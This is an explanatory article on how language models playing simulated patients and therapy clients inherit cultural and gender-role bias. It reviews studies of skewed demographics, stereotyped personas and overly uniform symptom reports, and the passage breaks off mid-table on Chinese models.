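# Cultural and gender-role bias in patients and therapy clients played by language models

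## Simulated patients and the bias they can inherit

A simulated patient is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, playing someone who has come for medical care. A student types or speaks a question, and the program answers as a person with chest pain, depression or a new cancer diagnosis. In counselling and psychotherapy the usual term is "simulated client", and researchers also use "virtual patient" and "AI standardized patient" for much the same thing. Clinicians train on these simulations and developers use them to test medical AI systems. Both uses depend on the simulated people resembling real ones, but they may differ from real people in systematic ways. A language model learns patterns about men, women, families and cultures from its training text, and these patterns can shape how it plays a patient even when they aren't in the written case.

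### From trained actors to language models

Patients played by language models are modelled on standardized patients, who are people, often actors, trained to play a patient for teaching or examination. They are called "standardized" because every student is meant to see the same case, performed in the same way. *Digital Standardized Patients* (Jia and Qi, 2026) dates the method to 1963, when the American neurologist Howard Barrows introduced it. Students use these encounters to practise taking a history, reasoning towards a diagnosis and breaking bad news without the risk that a clumsy sentence will hurt a real patient. Medical schools also base practical examinations on them.

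Actors need pay, rooms, schedules and rehearsal. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, list cost, availability, skill, demographic diversity and consistency as the limits of the method, and Jia and Qi add the emotional fatigue of the performers. Computerized patients existed before language models, but somebody had to script them. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, cite a survey in which 85% of custom-built cases had cost more than $10,000 each and taken over 16 months. Their own simulated patients needed a one-page case description. A conversation cost 51 cents on average with GPT-4 Turbo and 2 cents with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. (The survey priced the building of a case and Cook and colleagues the running of one conversation, so the two sums are not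 directly comparable.)

A program can also repeat a case as often as a student likes, which may be its most important feature. In March 2026, *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* compared students who practised with simulated patients to students who practised with human ones. Those who used simulated patients completed more rounds in the same training time and scored higher overall afterwards. Much of the advantage disappeared once the analysis adjusted for starting level and number of rounds.

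Li and Lutfi (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, reviewed 39 studies and found that most cases came from internal medicine and mental health, and that few patients had a rare illness or several illnesses at once. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, argue that actors cannot cover the full social and demographic variety of patients and that language models could probably cover more of it. A school with no elderly Vietnamese actor can write a persona for an elderly Vietnamese patient within a minute, but whether the student meets a believable person or a biased caricature depends largely on the language model.

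The evidence so far favours using simulated patients to supplement actors rather than replace them. In *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient* (Yanagita, 2026), 48 Japanese medical students interviewed both a text-only patient running on GPT-4o and a human one. Specialists rated the students' interviews slightly higher with the human (23.9 points against 22.7), while the students reported similar rapport with both and felt more actively engaged with the program. Typing without seeing a face may account for part of the gap. Haut and colleagues ran a randomized trial of SOPHIE, a talking avatar of a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer. The 51 participants, students and practising clinicians, either practised with the avatar for half an hour or read about the same skills, and the avatar group improved more in later conversations with actors. This result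 does not show that practising with an avatar is as good as practising with a human patient. Medical students at the University of St Andrews already rehearse on a simulator called SimPatient, according to OpenAI's company newsletter *Practice Before the Stakes Are Real* (2026).

The other main use of simulated patients is to test clinical AI systems before they talk to real ones. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary tests fall short because a written exam question gives all the facts at once, whereas a doctor has to get them by asking. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients to test AI systems that explain to hospital patients how to look after themselves at home. Its designers take each simulated patient's age, gender, ethnicity and diagnoses from hospital records, then assign a temperament, an education level and a level of health literacy. *From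 Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) does something similar for AI systems that conduct psychiatric interviews, and *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) uses simulated clients to look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems that offer therapy.

### How a simulation is put together

Every simulated patient runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that a company has trained on a vast amount of text and then tuned to follow instructions. Few research groups make their own. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*, found that 22 of the 23 studies that had tested simulated patients used OpenAI's GPT models, and 20 of the 23 did no further training. Simulators that look independent may therefore share an underlying model and any bias it has.

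A simulated patient is defined mostly by text given to the model. The persona gives the patient's name, age, complaint, temperament and way of speaking. The scenario sets the situation, such as a first visit to an emergency department. The dialogue history holds what both sides have said so far. Software joins these with the newest question into one input, the prompt, and the model continues it. In PatientSim, the medical facts come from 170 real hospital records, which Kyung and colleagues combine with 37 personas that vary in personality, command of the language, memory for past illnesses and degree of confusion. Jia and Qi describe a simpler method, in which a teacher fills in a department, a diagnosis and the kind of conversation to practise. The program assembles a prompt from these fields, and the model must infer how the patient understands the illness, what worries them most and what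 they want from the doctor.

Suppose a persona reads: "You are Dana, 41, a bus driver. You have slept badly for two months and feel worn out. Your spouse pressed you to see a doctor. Keep your answers short." The trainee asks who else is at home. The software sends the model the persona, the conversation so far and this question. The model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token it knows, the software draws one, usually favouring the likelier ones, and the process repeats with that token added. After "I live with my", the word "spouse" in the persona makes both "husband" and "wife" plausible next words. The persona does not give Dana's sex or the spouse's, so the relative probability of the two words depends on the text the model learned from and on its later tuning.

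Suppose the reply is "I live with my husband and our two kids, and by the time I've fed everyone the evening's gone." This is a good answer, but it gives Dana a husband, two children and the job of feeding them, and most readers will now picture a woman. None of this is in the persona. A default assumption is a detail of this kind, which the model adds where the persona leaves a point open.

Simulators have to add details because no patient profile can cover everything a doctor might ask. Kyung and colleagues tried eight language models as the patient, among them GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. Depending on the model, 32% to 49% of the sentences they assessed included at least one detail that wasn't in the patient's profile. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of such sentences from Llama 3.3 at 3.91 out of 4 on average. Clinicians would very likely find Dana's husband and her cooking plausible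 too.

Some simulators add a controller, a component that steers the patient's behaviour from turn to turn. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. After each remark by the psychiatrist, the system updates a record of the patient's emotional state and level of trust. A learning algorithm then selects one of seven feelings, one of four stances towards the clinician, one of eight kinds of reply and one of three levels of strength, which makes 672 possible behaviours. The system withholds sensitive facts until the psychiatrist has earned enough trust and asked the right sort of question. Finally, the language model puts the chosen behaviour into words.

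A controller of this kind could make Dana sad, guarded and brief, but the foundation model would still supply the husband and the cooking. The design of Mohta and colleagues could even make such details persist. Because long consultations don't fit conveniently into a prompt, the model receives the last 12 exchanges and a running summary of what the patient has disclosed, including details that were never in the original profile. The summary keeps the patient consistent, but it can also cause a detail the model guessed in the third minute to be treated as fact in the thirtieth.

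### What inherited bias means

*Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which two agents running on GPT-4o mini play a couple in conflict while a therapist talks with both. In the limitations section, Wang, Jin and colleagues caution that the agents inherit biases from the foundation models, including "Western-centric assumptions about relationship dynamics, gender roles, and emotional expression". Twenty-one therapists tried the system and rated its realism, but the evaluation did not compare the agents' behaviour across genders or cultures, so it does not show how strong these assumptions are or whether they surfaced in the sessions at all.

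Inherited bias is a systematic slant in the simulated patient that comes from the foundation model rather than the case description. One simulated Dana who cooks dinner doesn't show a slant, but ninety-five out of a hundred would be worth investigating. If a teacher writes a nagging wife into the persona, the stereotype comes from the teacher, so it isn't inherited bias. In *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for simulations of people in general, between limits of the language model and flaws in the design around it. They trace cultural bias to training text that is mostly English and Western. Their measurements come from models that are now old, so their explanation is more useful than their numbers.

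The couples paper has an example of the other kind of bias. Its scenarios build on the demand-withdraw pattern, a conflict cycle in which one partner presses and criticizes while the other avoids or shuts down, and the researchers warn that this framework may not suit every culture. If so, the bias would come from the design, and using a different foundation model would not remove it.

Inherited bias can also appear when the persona names a group. The model may then stereotype the group, exaggerating its traits or portraying its members as all alike. Jia and Qi warn of this for patients from particular regions, age groups and educational backgrounds, but their paper is a viewpoint article and reports no measurements.

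A gender role is an expectation about how men or women should behave, feel or divide tasks. A simulator could reproduce such expectations even if its patients exactly matched the sex ratio of a real clinic, for example by making every woman cry and every man change the subject.

Culture here means a group's shared expectations about illness, family, authority and how to speak to a doctor. These expectations affect which complaints a patient mentions. Someone in distress may report sadness or somatic (bodily) symptoms such as fatigue, pain or poor sleep. A culturally shared way of expressing suffering is called an idiom of distress.

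Experiments usually vary the country in the persona, which is only a rough stand-in for culture. Jia and Qi cite a survey by Liu and colleagues of 500 patients in China and 500 in the United Kingdom, in which the Chinese patients reported poorer communication with their doctors, less involvement in decisions and less expression of emotion. Liu and colleagues linked these differences to power distance (how far people accept unequal authority) and to collectivist attitudes. Both vary widely among people of the same nationality, by generation, region, schooling and migration, so a model that gives every patient from China the national average would be wrong about most of them.

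Cook and colleagues looked for bias directly. Three of the investigators, all physicians, were told to flag any stereotyping or disparagement in 60 conversations, and flagged none. That is mildly reassuring about those conversations, but they were based on only two written scenarios, one about a chronic cough and one about diabetes, as *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* also points out. A reader who judges patients one at a time can tell whether each is believable, but can't easily tell whether the whole group resembles a real population.

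### A biased patient is not a biased clinician

Inherited bias here refers only to bias in the model playing the patient. For example, a model playing a woman with chest pain might blame the pain on nerves, whatever the case file contains. Much of the debate about bias in medical AI instead concerns models that diagnose or treat, such as an AI doctor that orders an ECG for a man with chest pain but recommends rest to a woman with the same complaint.

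In a test, bias in an AI doctor can be hard to tell apart from bias in the simulated patients. An AI doctor that orders fewer investigations for simulated women than for simulated men may be treating the women unfairly, or it may be responding sensibly because the patient model had them complain of less. Sometimes the same foundation model plays both doctor and patient. Kyung and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the doctor throughout, including when it was also the patient. GPT-4 Turbo played both parts in 12 of the 60 conversations that Cook and colleagues collected.

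## How a model fills in what the persona leaves out

Dana's husband, children and cooking came from the model, and assumptions like these can enter a simulated patient at four points. The foundation model has general leanings from its training text and later tuning. Where the persona omits a detail, the model makes a default assumption. Where the persona names a group, the model may produce a stereotyped portrayal. Finally, the people who build the simulator add assumptions that don't come from the foundation model, through the theory they work from, the scenarios they write and the experts who check the results.

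### Training text and later tuning

Companies take most of their training text from the web. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) describes six widely used collections of such text. The Wikipedia collection has about 4.3 billion tokens, and RefinedWeb, a filtered copy of part of the web, has about 600 billion. English dominates the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. (A count of websites is only a rough guide to what a model reads, because developers filter what they collect.)

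Researchers usually measure the values a model has picked up by giving it a questionnaire written for people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two such questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models. One covers moral intuitions such as loyalty and care, and the other asks whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. On both, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, wherever their developer was based. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly. This matters for simulated patients because prompts often state a patient's nationality in a similar line. Part of the gap may come from the moral questionnaire itself, since even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual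 Chinese respondents, but the models leaned towards the American answers much more strongly.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different questionnaire and got a more mixed result. With no country stated, five of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave answers closest to the profile of the United States out of six countries. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six. When the researchers told the models to answer as French people, the answers of all eight were closer to the American profile than to the French one.

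The general direction of these results is more reliable than any one model's exact position. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tried to place twelve models on a map that social scientists use to compare national values. Ten answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten landed in the self-expression half, as earlier GPT models had. But changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model by up to 2.4 units, a shift comparable to the distance between countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" landed among Catholic European countries on the same kind of map, so "Western" fits the evidence as a whole better than "American".

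Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, framed for users from ten countries. This is a little closer to a consultation than a questionnaire is. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, it was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was about 1.8 points for arranged marriage and for women's careers after marriage, while advice on challenging a manager was slightly more collectivist than the survey answers. These differences are rough because they treat the scores given by the models and the rescaled survey averages as if they were on the same scale.

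None of these studies had a model play a patient. Given their results, a simulated patient will likely lean Western when the persona gives no background, but the studies don't measure how strongly.

Tuning after the initial training can shift these leanings. Developers usually tune a model on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages and found that the example answers largely set the opinions the models expressed. A small Llama model became much more neutral about immigration after training on one popular dataset and more supportive of it after another. The comparisons changed little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values.

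Tuning can also amplify an imbalance in the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed the typical opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100%, and trained three models on the mixtures. A model amplifies an imbalance if, for example, it is trained on a 70–30 mixture and then gives the larger group's opinion more than 70% of the time. All three models amplified imbalances on questions covered in training, though reasoning before answering reduced the effect. The groups differed by party, education or religion, so the experiment did not directly test gender or nationality.

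Tuning can also push models in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that it made Llama more willing to put personal preference above cultural norms and made DeepSeek and Mistral less willing. A simulator's patients could therefore change when its designers switch models, even if the personas stay the same.

The evidence on gender looks different from the evidence on culture. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared open models' labels with those of people from different backgrounds. The models' labels most closely matched those of White and college-educated people, but they matched men's and women's labels equally well. This does not rule out stereotypes about how men and women behave, which may appear only when a model has to portray someone.

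### Default assumptions where the persona is silent

A model can determine a patient's gender before it writes anything about the patient. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues showed this in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). They asked the model for short descriptions of patients with a given illness. For multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States.

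The researchers then looked for where the model represents gender. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Ahsan and colleagues ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and copied the activations for "Male" at one layer. They then asked for a patient with multiple sclerosis and replaced the activations for the last token of the illness's name with the copied ones. When they did this at layer 18 and at least doubled the copied activations, every patient was male. In the example they print, little else of substance changed. Activations copied from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer had the same effect.

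Race was spread across more layers than gender. An early layer and several middle ones mattered, and changing a single layer had less effect than it did for gender. Changing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

A hidden gender can also influence what the model writes next. The researchers gave the model hospital notes with every mention of gender removed and used the same technique to make it treat the patient as a woman or as a man. It judged the patient to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when it treated the patient as a woman. These findings all come from one small model, and others may represent gender differently. But if tiredness and a worried spouse signal gender to a model as the name of an illness does, the findings suggest how Dana could have become a woman before the trainee asked about home.

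Defaults can also make simulated patients too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, starts with a mathematical limit on how much they can differ. The limit uses entropy, written H, which measures variety in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit, and a choice among four carries 2. Suppose a designer picks personas from a fixed set and the model fills in a questionnaire for each one. Then:

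H(answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(each answer | persona)

The left side is the variety among all the completed questionnaires. On the right, H(persona) is the variety among the personas, and Σ adds up the randomness that remains in each answer once the persona is known. The study calls this limit an information budget.

The variety in the answers is the variety that comes from the persona plus the variety that remains once the persona is known. The first part can't exceed the variety of the personas themselves. The second is largest when the answers vary independently of one another, and it then equals the sum of the remaining variety in the answers to each question.

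If a persona specifies only a patient's sex and one of four severities of depression, the model has to supply whatever distinguishes one moderately depressed woman from another. The severity carries at most 2 bits of information and the sex, one of two options, at most 1 more, which makes 3 bits and eight possible personas. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has nine questions with four possible answers each, so there are 262,144 ways to fill it in, and telling them all apart would take 18 bits.

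The models added very little variation of their own. When personas named only a severity, each answer carried an average of 0.29 to 0.73 bits of information, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits among real people with the same total scores. At those rates, one persona yields the equivalent of at most 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers, compared with roughly 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

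The budget limits how much the answers can vary but doesn't predict what they will be. The study's average-patient hypothesis is that a model given only the condition and its severity will answer each question at the level typical for that combination. Every question on the PHQ-9 concerns a core symptom of depression, so a moderately depressed simulated patient should report nearly all of them at a middling level, whereas a real patient might sleep terribly but eat normally.

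The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on eight questionnaires. They compared simulated patients with real respondents who had the same total score, so that differences in overall severity could not explain the results. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real respondents' answers, depending on the model and the questionnaire. At the higher PHQ-9 totals, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for no more than 4.5%. The simulated patients' symptoms also went together less realistically. Poor sleep and fatigue, for instance, were less closely linked than in real people.

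Even people who were faking resembled injured students more closely than the models did. In an earlier experiment, students pretended to have been injured to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, while models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often.

Simulated patients tended to omit less typical symptoms. On a questionnaire about bodily complaints, 76% of real respondents reported fainting spells, compared with 21% of simulated patients with the same total scores. If models learn what a typical patient is like mostly from Western text, they might also omit complaints that are common elsewhere, but the study did not test this.

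Adding detail to the persona helped only partly. The table shows how much simulated patients varied on the PHQ-9, as a percentage of the variation among real respondents with the same total scores. Each figure is the median of seven models. TalkDep is a published simulator of patients with depression, and CACTUS is a published simulator of counselling clients.

| What the model received | Variation (real people = 100) |
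|---|---|
| One line naming a severity | 16 |
| The same line and a short biography | 23 |
| The same line and a reminder that people differ | 29 |
| A target total score instead of a severity | 35 |
| A CACTUS client's intake form | 39 |
| A detailed TalkDep persona | 41 |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48 |

The biography gave a name, an age, an occupation and a source of stress, the details a teacher might add to a diagnosis to create a patient. These details had little effect on which symptoms the patient reported. Larger models did not reliably vary the symptoms more, and reasoning before answering did not remove the problem.

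Interviews showed the same uniformity. Seven models played patients, given only a severity level, and another model rated the transcripts. It found all eight PHQ-9 symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5% of the interviews. Among real respondents with the same total scores, 49–85% had all eight. The researchers also gave five models the symptom profile of a real survey respondent and asked them only to put it into words. This restored half to two thirds of the variation.

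The researchers also tested the interviewer and rater as a diagnostic system. It assigned the right severity to 42–61% of patients with a real profile, but to just 20–26% of those given only a severity label, mostly because the latter sounded more ill than their label. Those patients also had almost every symptom, so a system that reported every symptom as present would have seemed just as good at recognizing symptoms.

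*The Average Patient* did not test culture or gender, so applying its argument to them is an inference. If a persona adds the word "woman", the model might give the answers it most associates with depressed women, and all the simulated women would then be depressed in much the same way. Or the word might have little effect, as the biographies did, and simulated women and men would then be more alike than real ones. The argument is consistent with either outcome, because it implies only that one extra bit of information can't specify the differences among women, so the model has to supply them or leave them out.

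### Stereotyped portrayals where the persona names a group

When a prompt gives only a patient's demographic group, the model has to fill in what the person is like. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, each combining one of five ethnic categories with one of three genders (woman, man or nonbinary). The researchers counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for a reference group (White people or men). They also measured semantic diversity, or how much the texts about one group differ from each other in content.

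Descriptions of nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had more marked words and were less diverse, while descriptions of men were among the most diverse. Typical marked words were "resilience" and "strength" for Black women, "vibrant" and "heritage" for Hispanic women, and "faith" and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men. These words become a problem when they keep recurring across descriptions, even though none is insulting and a single description containing them might seem natural.

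Not every marked word reflects a stereotype. Lutz and colleagues assume that a self-description shouldn't differ because of race or gender alone, and they did not compare the models' texts with real people's. Their assumption is too strict for simulated patients, because some differences between groups of patients are real and a good simulator should reproduce them.

The wording of the persona mattered too. A title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", led to fewer marked words than an explicit label such as "a Hispanic woman". An interview format, in which the persona states its gender and ethnicity in reply to questions, led to fewer marked words than a direct "You are" instruction. With explicit labels, some models playing Hispanic personas answered in another language, although every prompt was in English. But the models also misread some names, sometimes taking surnames common among Black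 Americans to be French. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was one of the two worst performers, and the small OLMo-2-7B did best.

A default assumption and a stereotype can bias a model's output in opposite directions. In Jeripity Venkata's study, advice for Japanese users was the only exception to the general bias toward individualism. It was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers from Japan, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. The result depends partly on the measure, which treats acceptance of divorce and low religiosity as individualism and so rates Japan as more individualist than the United States. Still, it suggests that designers who add "from Japan" to a persona because the simulated patient seems too American may replace one distortion with another.

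### What the designer adds

Designers build some assumptions into the simulator before any model runs. Wang and colleagues, in their critique of human simulations, note that designers often reduce complicated emotions to a few categories or a numerical score. A theory of therapy can also narrow how clients are portrayed. CACTUS, for example, builds its clients for cognitive behavioural therapy, which looks for distorted thoughts behind a person's distress, and it records such thoughts for each client. When *The Average Patient* added such thoughts to the intake forms, variation on the PHQ-9 did not increase (37% of the real level with them, 39% without).

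The choice of personas can also change which symptoms appear. When the persona was a single line naming a severity, 84–100% of simulated patients reported suicidal thoughts, depending on the model. The figure was 32–72% with TalkDep's personas and 0–20% with CACTUS's intake forms, compared with 42% among real respondents. A trainee who practised only with CACTUS clients might rarely meet a suicidal one, and the cause would be the intake forms rather than the foundation model.

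Expert review doesn't always catch such problems. Three clinical psychologists helped write the TalkDep personas, yet all 17 models using them still varied 1.6 to 4.8 times less than real respondents. Reading personas one at a time shows whether each patient is believable, but not whether many simulated patients together match the real group. Reviewers may also share the designer's assumptions. Psychologists used to clients who talk readily about their feelings may not notice that no simulated client complains only of stomach pain.

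Running the same personas on a different foundation model can help show where a bias comes from. If the bias disappears, the first model was probably responsible. If it remains, the designer may be responsible, or the two models may share it, as the American and Chinese models did in the study by Haslett and colleagues.

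## Which patients the models invent: sex, age and ethnicity

A teacher who wants a simulated patient may ask only for "a patient with heart failure", leaving the model to choose the name, age, sex and ethnicity. The model makes these default assumptions before the dialogue begins. Researchers can measure them fairly easily by requesting a thousand patients and comparing their demographics with a census or disease statistics.

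### When the request names no illness

For *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) asked two OpenAI models to pretend to be a patient in the United Kingdom, 250 times each, without specifying age, sex or ethnicity. One model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. They call the other GPT-4-mini, but its version date matches that of GPT-4o mini, which Wang and colleagues used for their simulated couples. The models stated the patients' ages, and the researchers inferred sex from first names.

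| | 2021 census | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49% | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| Under 25 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 or over | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest five-year age group | 30–34 (7.0%) | 35–39 (59.2%) | 45–49 (70.8%) |
| Different full names in 250 patients | – | 104 | 9 |

The oldest patient from GPT-3.5 was 47 and the oldest from GPT-4-mini was 56. Older people see doctors more often than younger adults do, so the ages of real patients probably differ from those in these cohorts even more than census ages do.

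GPT-4-mini named its patient John 186 times and used the surname Smith 211 times. This repetition helps explain the sex ratio. Each request starts afresh, so the model cannot balance new patients against earlier ones. If "John" is the most likely first name on one request, it is also the most likely on the next, and software that favours likely tokens will keep choosing it. A model could therefore produce 93% men even if, when asked directly, it would not tend to say that 93% of patients are men.

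The results on ethnicity are weaker. Veenhuizen and O'Malley ran the patients' names through a tool that estimates ethnicity from census records. It classed 74.4% of the GPT-3.5 patients as White British, matching the census figure, and none as Black or Asian, although these groups make up about 13% of the population. But a Black British man may well be called John Smith, and a tool that uses only names would probably misclassify him. GPT-4-mini produced too few names for the tool to work.

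Outside medicine, models also default to a narrow range of people. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models answers to a personality test and had them invent the person who gave them. The invented people were disproportionately young, educated, white, Western and heterosexual, with progressive politics.

### When the request names an illness

The illness named in a prompt affects the sex and ethnicity of the patients a model invents. OLMo exaggerated the share of women among patients with multiple sclerosis, as GPT-4 had in an earlier study. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 for 1,000 vignettes (short case descriptions) of each of 18 illnesses. Where the vignette gave a gender, 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients and 97% of those with rheumatoid arthritis were women. Of 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis,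 an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. For illnesses that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it described men much more often than women.

Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare in these vignettes, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common. Changing the randomness setting made little difference. When the prompt said that the user taught medicine in Canada or Norway, GPT-4 produced more White patients for most illnesses, although Zack and colleagues point out that Canada is more racially diverse than the United States.

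As a correction, they also asked GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, but this had no substantial effect. When asked instead to avoid bias, it produced too many women and too many Black patients for every illness, regardless of who actually gets it.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the GPT-4 test with two newer models, OpenAI's o3-mini and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were released in January 2025 and reason in writing before they answer. The researchers used the same 18 illnesses, specified a US population and collected 36,000 vignettes. For each illness, they subtracted a group's real share of patients from its share in the vignettes. If 60% of the generated HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the error would be +20 percentage points.

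The share of Black patients was too high by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. In the worst cases, the excess reached 75 and 81 points, respectively. Both models produced too many Black patients with sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) and ordinary high blood pressure. The share of women was too low by a median of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1, but for some illnesses it was more than 30 points too high. When an illness is somewhat more common in one sex, both models assigned that sex to too many of the patients.

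These medians describe a list of illnesses that Zack and colleagues chose partly for their known or supposed links to particular groups, so they would probably be smaller for a random sample of diseases. The number of illnesses with an error of more than 20 points is still a useful way to compare the models:

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 20 points for at least one racial group | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
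| Error above 20 points for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, whose main prompts did not name a country, so small differences between the columns mean little. There is no sign that reasoning fixed the problem, and it may have made it worse. Docking and colleagues read the written reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes and found that the model chose a patient's background by noting that the illness was "more prevalent in" some group, without citing any figures. A model following that rule picks the same group every time, whether the group makes up 55% of patients or 95%.

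A model asked for one patient can reasonably choose a typical one, such as a Black woman for a textbook case of sarcoidosis. Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be producing typical cases rather than representative samples. But if someone builds a collection by repeating the request, typical patients will be overrepresented. Each patient may be believable individually (case-level plausibility), but the collection will lack population-level fidelity, meaning that it won't match the real group.

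### Comparing a generated sex ratio with the real one

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for 1,000 cases of each of 15 cardiovascular conditions. GPT-4 made 901 of its 1,000 heart failure patients men, though men are about half of the people with heart failure in the United States.

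The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points, 90 − 50 = 40. If the model chose men and women with equal probability, a thousand requests would give about 500 men, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. The observed 901 is 25 standard deviations above 500, which is too far to be explained by chance.

Another measure compares the ratios of men to women:

(901 / 99) ÷ (50 / 50) = 9.1

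GPT-4 produced about nine men for every woman, although the real ratio is one to one. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, a study of AI-generated images, sets thresholds that can be applied to this ratio. It rates a sex ratio as accurate if it differs from the real one by a factor of less than 1.5, imprecise if between 1.5 and 3, and wrong if larger.

The two measures can give different results. GPT-4's multiple sclerosis patients were 95.7% women. If the real share is 76%, the figure that Ahsan and colleagues compared with OLMo's, the difference is just under 20 points, which would fall just below the threshold that Docking and colleagues used. But GPT-4 produced 22 women for every man, while the real ratio would be about three to one. These ratios differ by a factor of 7, well into the "wrong" range. Differences in points understate an error when the real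 share is lopsided, and the underrepresented patients are the minority that students are already most likely to overlook.

At this rate, a teacher's set of 20 heart failure cases would contain two women on average instead of ten, and about one set in eight would contain no women.

GPT-4o did somewhat better than GPT-4. It produced too many men for 11 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, while GPT-4 did so for 14 conditions, by an average of 30. GPT-4o produced too many women for the other four conditions. It still made 93% of its heart attack patients men, compared with 61% in reality.

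All such comparisons depend on the reference figure. Krieger and colleagues took theirs from public health data and a database of hospital stays, but people admitted to hospital with a disease are not a random sample of those who have it. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) examines this problem for personas in general by comparing one fixed set with official statistics from different months and under different definitions of the population. The choice of reference affects how skewed the set appears. This matters little when the error is 40 points, but could determine whether a model is judged biased when the error is five.

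### Chinese models and Chinese patients

Docking and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, for American patients. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, compared patients invented by Chinese models with the Chinese population. They asked Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite and Baichuan2-turbo for cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B, and compared 8,289 usable cases with national surveys.

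Together, the three models produced too many men. Ernie was the most skewed, with men making up 79.2% of its patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42.4% in the national data. Exaggeration of a real difference cannot explain this result, because most of the patients in the national data were women.

The models differed in the ethnicity of the patients they invented. The table shows the percentage of patients who belonged to an ethnic minority, meaning any group other than the Han majority.

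| Illness | National data | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
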